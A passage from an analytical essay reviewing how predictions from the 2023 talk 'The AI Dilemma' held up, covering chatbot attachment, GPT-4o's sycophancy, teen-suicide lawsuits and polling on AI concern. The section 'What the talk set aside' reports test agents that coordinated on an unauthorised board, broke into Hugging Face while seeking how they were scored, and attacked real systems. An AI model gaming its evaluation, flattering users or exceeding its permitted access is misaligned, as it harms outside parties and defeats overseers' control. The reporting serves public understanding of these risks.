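Raskin's claim that China often follows American work closely has held up better. The Chinese start-up 01.AI based the design of its first model on Llama, the Meta model whose leak he described. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek, another Chinese company, had trained a model on the output of OpenAI's models. This technique, called distillation, requires access to a released product.

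The pair also made the more specific prediction that slower American releases would slow China down. Nobody can check this, because American companies never slowed their releases enough. Distillation suggests that slower release would have had some effect. But DeepSeek also published efficient training methods of its own, and the best models that anyone can download are now Chinese, so China is much less dependent on American leaks than it was in March 2023.

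### The race to intimacy

In the talk's version of the race to intimacy, whichever chatbot gets the "primary intimate relationship in your life" wins. For this to come true, many people would have to become attached to chatbots, companies would have to encourage that attachment because of competition from rivals, and the winner would have to profit.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents about technology, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). It found that 72% had used an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. A third had chosen to discuss something serious with an AI companion instead of a person.

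Strong attachment is rarer, but OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of its users in a given week, or about a million out of 700 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known experiment on whether chatbots cause such dependence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

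People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end of the study. But the participants chose how long to spend, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The features that the researchers assigned at random had smaller and less consistent effects. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. Every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Like much of the research on social media, the study found a worrying pattern among heavy users without establishing its cause.

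There is clearer evidence that companies can encourage attachment, even by accident. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model seemed slightly off, but trials with ordinary users went well, and OpenAI released it.

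The GPT-4o case resembles social media more closely than the talk predicted. Harris had said that the new systems had no particular target, but OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on its users' approval and got a model that sought it. The thumbs-up button did for GPT-4o roughly what the Like button does for a feed. However, OpenAI attributed the error to its training and testing, not to pressure from competitors.

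Four months later, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many users had grown fond of the old model, and their protests led the company to restore it for paying subscribers within days. Attachment evidently gives people a reason to pay, and a company that ignores it risks losing customers to a rival.

### The lawsuits over young users

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, became an extreme example of this. Former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas founded the company in 2021. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* of the company puts its audience at more than 20 million people a month, most of them young, and notes that it advertised "AI that feels alive".

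One of them was Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October. Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that she was the first person in the United States to sue an AI company for wrongful death over a child's suicide. According to her lawyers at Tech Justice Law, chatbot characters sent Sewell romantic messages, and one urged him to stay "loyal" by avoiding other women. After he mentioned suicidal thoughts, the chatbot kept returning to the subject.

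ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reports that Character.AI had introduced a more restricted model for under-18s and a notice after an hour's use. Google said it never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's models. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

CHT was an expert consultant to Garcia's lawyers. It researched the app's design, explained the technology to the legal team and helped to publicise the case. CHT says it also shaped the argument that the race to build AGI had led Character.AI to neglect safety. Although the conversations are independent evidence of what the chatbot did, the lawsuit is an awkward test of Harris and Raskin's prediction because CHT supplied the account of why the company built it that way.

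In May 2025 the judge rejected most of the defendants' attempts to have the case dismissed. The two sides then settled, so no jury decided what caused Sewell's death. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that a court filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed the agreement, and that the defendants also settled four other cases.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", according to Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million and also cited high development costs. Disney's opening bid of $20 million was less than 2% of investors' valuation of the company in March 2023. On 4 November the court approved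 rules for an auction, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

Character.AI became close to millions of teenagers and still went bankrupt. Raskin's claim that such intimacy "wins" was too simple, at least for a company with no other business. The intimacy may still be valuable to someone else. State attorneys general have asked the court to address children's safety and privacy before the company sells its data, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*.

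The cases against OpenAI continue. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had started using ChatGPT for homework, died by suicide. The Center for Humane Technology helped launch the case. Its *Litigation Case Study* says that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI replied in court that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides could be right about the messages, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and undermine that advice in the next.

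A California judge combined the Raines' case with others in February 2026. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families say OpenAI put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter rules that apply to defective products. In July, Swift (2026) reported that the litigation could take years, in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*.

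States have sued OpenAI too, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these suits to the recent ones against Meta. The states cite ChatGPT's flattery and its imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged. OpenAI says it has age-specific protections that many competitors lack, including parental controls and break reminders (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

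The number of lawsuits is weak evidence of how often chatbots cause deaths. About nine people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, more than 60,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the product had no effect. The conversations are better evidence, because they record what the chatbot told a particular person and when.

Raskin had wrongly expected the harm from chatbots to be as hard to point to as the harm from social media. Lawyers suing over a feed have to argue about the combined effect of thousands of posts by strangers, whereas a chatbot company's own software produces every reply, and the logs survive. Causation is still difficult to prove, but the families could show the public the exact replies they were complaining about.

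### What the talk set aside

Harris and Raskin had left loss of control out of their main argument. In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organisations.

In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

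Anthropic described four incidents involving its own models in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026). It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet, and they attacked real systems. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions in these four cases.

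These incidents fit a modest definition of loss of control, since the systems acted against their operators' intentions and nobody stopped them in time. They were not the catastrophe that Raskin had described and set aside, because the agents were pursuing goals that their developers had set for a test, and people found out and investigated. The incidents happened during testing, so slower public release wouldn't have prevented them.

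Harris made one remark in the talk that anticipated this kind of behaviour. He compared the standard method of training models to behave, in which people reward good answers and penalise bad ones, to clicker-training a nine-year-old. "As soon as you leave the room", he said, the child will stop doing what you asked. He overstated the case when he added that there was no research on how to align AI in the longer term. But his comparison captured how a system can learn what earns a reward without adopting the aim behind it, and it fits well with METR's account of agents trying to discover how their test was scored. By March 2026 he was saying on The Great Simplification that models could recognise a test and change their behaviour.

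It is less clear whether rivalry caused the break-ins. A less hurried company might have checked its network settings more carefully, but neither METR's findings nor Anthropic's assessment establishes that. The states' lawsuits against OpenAI may reveal more. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' complaints cite the Hugging Face incident alongside the harm to teenagers, and Iowa has made OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents a separate claim.

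### Where the successful predictions came from

Some of these predictions came from Harris and Raskin's experience with social media, and others from looking at what AI systems could already do.

| Prediction in the talk | Result by December 2026 | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Voice-clone scams on families | Borne out, though nobody knows the scale | Watching AI |
| AI that finds and exploits software flaws | Borne out | Watching AI |
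| AI that helps to build stronger AI | Borne out | Watching AI |
| A race to intimacy | Mostly borne out, but rivalry's part is unproven | Social media |
| AI more persuasive than any human | Partly: it beats ordinary people in some experiments | Both |
| All content-based verification breaks in 2023 | Partly: the weakness was real, the date wrong | Watching AI |
| China follows American work closely | Partly: it did, but now leads in downloadable models | Watching AI |
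| Harm from AI will be as hard to point to as harm from social media | Not borne out for chatbots, which leave a record | Social media |
| China keeps chatbots from its own public | Not borne out | Watching AI |
| 2024 is the last human election | Too vague to judge, and not due until 2028 | Both |
| Slower American releases would slow China | Nobody has tested it | Watching AI |
| "Double exponential" progress, "reality collapse" | Too vague to judge | Both |

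Three of the four clearest successes were predictions that came from watching AI. Raskin had seen a model write a working attack and had read the research on self-improvement, and he reasonably assumed that models would get better at both. Someone who had never thought about social media could have made the same predictions from the same demonstrations.

These predictions were also fairly easy, because what they described had already begun. The race to intimacy was harder to see in March 2023, when most people thought of ChatGPT as a tool for writing essays, but the pair knew what to look for from their experience with social media. They asked what a company would compete for once its product could hold a conversation, and this led them to warn about companionship, dependence and children. Even for this prediction, they had some direct evidence. Harris mentioned Replika, an app that was already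 selling artificial friends, and Raskin had tested Snapchat's chatbot on the day of the talk.

The precedent has been just as useful to plaintiffs. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which began by representing people harmed by social media, represents Garcia and is involved in the cases against OpenAI. Its lawyers already knew how to argue that a company's design choices, and not just the words on the screen, had harmed a child. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) argues that AI companies face the same legal strategy as social media companies did, but with fewer defences.

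## Whether the social-media precedent persuaded mainstream audiences

Lawyers have made good use of the comparison with social media, but Harris and Raskin also tried to persuade the public. Millions of people heard them. It is much harder to find out how many remember the comparison, how many became more worried about AI afterwards, and how many of those would have been just as worried without it.

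### Who heard the argument, and who remembers it

More than 100 invited leaders saw the talk in New York, and the recording made in San Francisco has had 3.6 million views, by the Center for Humane Technology's count. Harris and Raskin then took the argument to NBC, and Harris took it to the Senate's AI Insight Forum. He has also spoken on programmes whose audiences rarely overlap. In 2023 he went on the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show, and in autumn 2026 Fox News Radio and the left-wing news programme Democracy Now! broadcast interviews with him within three weeks of each other.

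CHT also credits the talk with introducing "the AI race" into mainstream conversation, which can't be right. More than three years earlier, the Carnegie Endowment (2019) had published a commentary complaining that AI had "gotten caught up in the 'race' narrative". That commentary was about the United States and China, whereas Harris and Raskin did more to popularise the idea of a dangerous race between companies, using social media as the example.

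Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of the public whether they remember the talk, but there is some reason to doubt that many do. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups in August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and most of the participants had never heard of the incident (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). People who missed such recent news probably wouldn't remember a talk from 2023.

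But a few people with influence did remember it, including the producers of a film.

### The AI Doc

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* follows one of its directors, Daniel Roher, as he prepares to become a father and asks experts what AI will do to his child's world. Harris and Raskin appear in it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt review, *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Harris approached the producers after ChatGPT came out, and they chose AI as their next subject after watching *The AI Dilemma*.

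The film opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026 and made about $1.27 million, half of it in the first weekend, according to the box-office site The Numbers. At $12 a ticket, that is roughly 106,000 people, or about a thousandth of the audience Nate Hagens claimed for *The Social Dilemma*. The film reached Netflix on 15 September. CHT wrote in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people could now see it, a figure that counts subscribers rather than viewers.

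Critics mostly liked Roher's film. Apple TV's listing shows 49 positive reviews out of 56. The usual complaint was that Roher accepted whatever his interviewees told him, whether they predicted extinction or abundance.

Weiss-Blatt thought the film only appeared balanced. In her view, it presents Harris as a moderate between the pessimists and the enthusiasts, gradually adopts his position, and ends by recruiting the audience to his cause. She points out that CHT had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups worried about existential risk. Viewers deserved to know about this funding, though it doesn't make Harris wrong.

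Weiss-Blatt's fact-checking is uneven. Jeffrey Ladish, who studies dangerous AI behaviour, says in the film that an Anthropic model learned to blackmail someone "on its own". Weiss-Blatt replies that researchers worked through hundreds of prompts to get that result, and a viewer who doesn't know this will think the behaviour was more spontaneous than it was. She is less convincing on Connor Leahy's remark that selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI. She lists laws that already apply to AI, such as consumer protection and employment law, but sandwich shops have to obey those too, and they also get hygiene inspections.

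None of this shows what the film did to its viewers' opinions, because nobody has published a survey of them.

### Concern before and after March 2023

Americans were fairly relaxed about AI before ChatGPT. *Support for AI Development* (2024) cites a 2018 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, in which 41% of adults supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. It also describes 82 weekly surveys from 2020 onwards, in which average support never fell below the midpoint of the scale.

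The Pew Research Center asked Americans the same question before and after the talk. In December 2022, 38% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. That share was 52% in August 2023 and 50% in 2025, so the increase came in the eight months that included the talk.

Those months also included most people's first experience of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched on 30 November. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in May the heads of the leading laboratories signed a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. The talk received far less exposure than any of these. The United States has about 260 million adults, so a rise of 14 percentage points represents about 36 million people. Even if all 3.6 million views of the talk came from different American adults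 who each became concerned because of it, it would explain only a tenth of the rise.

Harris and Raskin could have had a larger effect through the journalists and officials who saw them, but that effect would be very hard to separate from everything else those people were hearing about AI that spring.

Demand for regulation is even harder to credit to the talk, because most Americans already supported it. In November 2022, 82% of American adults told a Harris Poll for the research organisation MITRE that they supported government regulation of AI. In January 2023, when Monmouth University asked about a specific federal agency modelled on the one that approves medicines, 55% were in favour. Later polls show widespread unease but no sudden shift in opinion. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast and 2.5% thought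 it was too slow. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 63% of registered voters were very or extremely worried about AI, up seven points in two years.

The open letters may have mattered less than their publicity suggests. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that very few people searched for "AI extinction" even after the letters came out. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had died by suicide after confiding in chatbots. CHT had helped Adam Raine's parents launch a lawsuit over one of these deaths. If CHT has changed public opinion about AI, it may have done so more through that lawsuit than through the talk.

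### The comparison in a poll question

One survey put Harris's argument to the public almost exactly as he makes it. In February 2024, *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presented 3,610 registered voters with a proposal to make companies test AI programs before release, along with arguments for and against. The argument in favour was that companies cut corners on safety testing to get to market ahead of their competitors, and that more caution about earlier technologies, including social media, might have spared people some of today's problems. Overall, 84% of voters found this argument convincing, including 82% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats.

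That is an impressive result for an argument about regulation, but the voters judged the whole paragraph. Nobody tested it without the line about social media, so voters may have agreed because of the line about cutting corners and hardly noticed the one about social media.

In a 2026 poll that asked about several industries separately, the polling company Verasight found that more people wanted significant regulation of AI than of any other industry except pharmaceuticals. Far fewer wanted it for social media. Verasight concludes that people see AI as a different and more serious kind of risk. If so, the public's worry about AI comes only partly from its worry about social media. However, some people may want less regulation of social media only because they think it is already too entangled with society to fix.

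### What changes people's minds

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst in every demographic group. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They think *The Day After* worked in 1983 because viewers had grown up with pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

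This explanation supports Harris and Raskin's approach, though the study didn't test it. Most people have spent an evening scrolling through a feed or know a teenager who can't put down a phone. Social media could therefore give them a personal experience to relate to AI's risks, which extinction can't.

The focus groups in the summer of 2026 were less encouraging. Engagious played scripts to conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt about each line. The firm had expected that opening with familiar problems, such as harm to children, would make the audience trust the warnings of catastrophe that followed. In July the scripts moved from those problems to the warnings of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging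 Face break-in, and both groups took the danger much more seriously.

The firm had also changed other parts of the script, and it didn't assign people to the versions at random, so the story may not explain all of the difference. But the July result is evidence against the idea that agreement about present harms leads naturally to concern about future ones. The conservatives already worried about what technology was doing to children, but they dismissed the catastrophe as speculation until they heard about an AI system that had actually escaped. They also supported all six safety policies that Engagious described, whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

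*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) found that real incidents involving AI had a similar effect. In a randomised experiment, people who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections were significantly more likely to support a complete stop to AI's development and use. Support was already high among those who hadn't, at 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats.

Frightening stories about the future can also persuade people. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments with 10,800 people that reading about existential risk made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. This weakens a common objection to talks like *The AI Dilemma*, that discussing extinction distracts people from existing problems.

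The study closest to the talk in form is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. The median estimate of the existential risk from AI, if development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it, and the people who knew least about the subject raised their estimates the most. This shows that a live talk can change minds, at least briefly. But these people had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, and half of them already put the risk at 50% or higher when they arrived.

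None of these studies compared a message that mentioned social media with the same message without it, so they can't isolate the effect of the precedent. They can show that people respond to warnings about AI, and sometimes which warnings work best.

### September 2026

The largest wave of alarm so far began in early September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios reports that his post drew more than 110 million views on X. That is 30 times as many as the talk received in three and a half years, though X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen.

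Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time senior current employees of Anthropic publicly agreed. One was Evan Hubinger, and many people took his estimate of the risk for marketing. President Trump and members of his administration were suspicious because the warnings came less than two months before the midterm elections.

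Pollsters began surveying the public almost at once. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported on 18 September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development but not stop it. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most people accepted that AI could destroy humanity. *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (International Business Times, 2026) covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which more than half said that slowing AI development would be good, and nearly three in four said technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found that worry was growing in Britain too.

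A poll from two months earlier, in July, allows a rough comparison. Whittaker (2026) reports in *Proceed with Caution* that the 1,000 registered voters surveyed for the think tank Third Way placed the pace of AI development in the bottom half of their concerns, far below online predators, scams and the misuse of personal data. Even so, 84% supported safety standards for the most powerful models. Coxon and his colleagues seem to have made the danger more prominent, but most voters already wanted such standards before he resigned.

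These warnings owed little to the social-media precedent. Coxon and Hubinger were credible because they had helped to build the technology, and neither needed a comparison with Facebook to make his case. To explain the alarm, Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, which is close to the plane comparison Harris used in 2023. The precedent may have made some people readier to believe the researchers. But *The AI Doc* arrived on Netflix within days of Coxon's post, so it would be hard to separate Harris's influence from Coxon's, even with a careful poll.

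### People who trust Harris more, and people who trust him less

Harris told the Associated Press that he hoped *The AI Doc* would be "kind of like 'An Inconvenient Truth' or 'The Social Dilemma' for AI". Many people would take that comparison as a recommendation, but Weiss-Blatt, who thinks *The Social Dilemma* was dishonest, quoted it in her review as a warning sign.

Harris probably gains credibility from having criticised social media early. In Whittaker's poll, 58% of voters had an unfavourable view of social media companies and only 20% had a favourable one. Just 7% would trust technology companies to set their own policies on child safety. Many in this audience will agree with a speaker who says the industry has broken its promises before. Because Harris doesn't sell AI, he also has an advantage over the executives whose warnings failed to convince conservatives in the focus groups.

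People can dislike Facebook without believing that Harris was right about it, and nobody has measured how much the public trusts him. His invitations from both Glenn Beck and *Democracy Now!* show that producers with very different politics expect their audiences to listen, but not what those audiences thought afterwards.

Almost all the evidence that the precedent drives people away comes from professional critics. Weiss-Blatt and the Daily Beast treated Harris's exaggerations about social media as a reason to dismiss him on AI. They might have dismissed him anyway, since they also object to AI warnings from people who were not involved in films about social media. Giansiracusa, by contrast, accepted much of the *New York Times* essay's account of social media but not several of its claims about AI.

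Ordinary sceptics may react differently from any of these writers. Someone who enjoys Instagram and thought the documentary was overblown could stop listening when Harris talks about AI, or could decide that this time he has a point. The precedent may well make his argument more persuasive to one group and less persuasive to another, so its average effect could be close to zero even if it strongly affects both.

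### Whether talk of a race feeds the race

Persuading people that AI is a race could also make the race worse. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that describing AI development as a race is risky even if there isn't one, because it encourages developers to neglect safety, makes cooperation harder and can help to start a race. Werner (2024) argues in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that laboratories and investors win government support by presenting AI as a contest with China, but also give China a reason to join in.

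Harris talks about the race in order to stop it, but his audience still hears that nobody is waiting. In the two-lab example, some labs do best by copying their rival, so convincing two such labs that the other is hurrying will make both hurry. But it is hard to see how anyone could propose an agreement to slow down without explaining why companies won't slow down alone.

Zhang and Dafoe tested several messages about an arms race in a 2018 survey of Americans, reported in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. One group read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another read a warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk. A third read the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of everyone.

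Only the Musk version had much effect. It reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI, even at the risk of worsening the race, by 27%. This is some evidence that critical talk of a race can reduce support for racing. But the Hawking version described the same danger and had little effect, so the result may depend on details unrelated to the argument. The experiment also can't show whether Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh are right, because all participants, including those who read no article, had first been told that leading analysts believed an arms race was beginning.

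The same survey showed that people don't see racing and cooperating as opposites, since support for one had almost no relation to support for the other (a correlation of −0.05). Later polls fit that pattern. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported that most people thought it crucial for America to lead in AI. Two months later, Balara reported that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid advancement aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. Quoting only one of these polls can make the public sound hawkish or cautious.

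Fear of a conflict might make cooperation seem more realistic. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, people who considered a scenario in which AI drives national conflict put the chance of a mutual US-Chinese pause at 19%, compared with 13% otherwise. The pilot had only 42 participants, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that China would ignore any limits America set for itself, and most of them wanted a binding international agreement.

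All this evidence is about the public. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's concern applies more to executives and officials, who can speed up AI development, but nobody has run the experiment on them.

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could find out fairly cheaply whether the comparison with social media persuades people. They would start by asking participants what they thought of earlier warnings about social media, ideally a week or more in advance so that the question didn't influence the answers. They would then give each person one of four texts at random:

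- an article about something unrelated;
- the argument that rivalry makes AI companies careless, using only evidence about AI;
- the same argument with an added paragraph on how competition for attention made social media harmful;
- the same argument with a paragraph of equal length about medicines, to check whether any familiar comparison would do.

Half the readers of each AI text would learn that the speaker had warned about social media years earlier, and the other half would learn only that he runs a nonprofit. This would separate the effect of the comparison from the effect of his reputation.

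*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gives an idea of how many people a persuasion experiment would need. Its 1,601 participants read short messages about unfamiliar policies, and the messages moved their views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers had calculated that 500 people per version would give them an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference.

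Suppose the comparison with social media helps persuade people who think the earlier warnings were right but backfires with those who think they were exaggerated. The numbers below are invented.

| View of the earlier warnings | Share of people | Effect of adding the comparison | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| They were right | 50% | +4 points | +2 |
| No firm view | 30% | 0 | 0 |
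| They were exaggerated | 20% | −5 points | −1 |

The average effect is only one point, and detecting it would take about 4,500 people per version because the number of people needed rises with the square of the precision. If researchers asked the question about social media first, they could look at each group separately and detect both the gain and the loss with about 900 people per version. The experiment would need about 6,300 people in total, since there would be seven versions: two descriptions of the speaker for each of the three AI texts, plus the unrelated article.

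The researchers should ask separately about slower public release and limits on what companies develop, because someone could finish the social media paragraph wanting the first but not the second. To test Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's concern directly, they should also give some readers a version of the argument without the word "race" and ask all readers whether America should speed up. A month later, they could contact everyone again to find out which effects had lasted.
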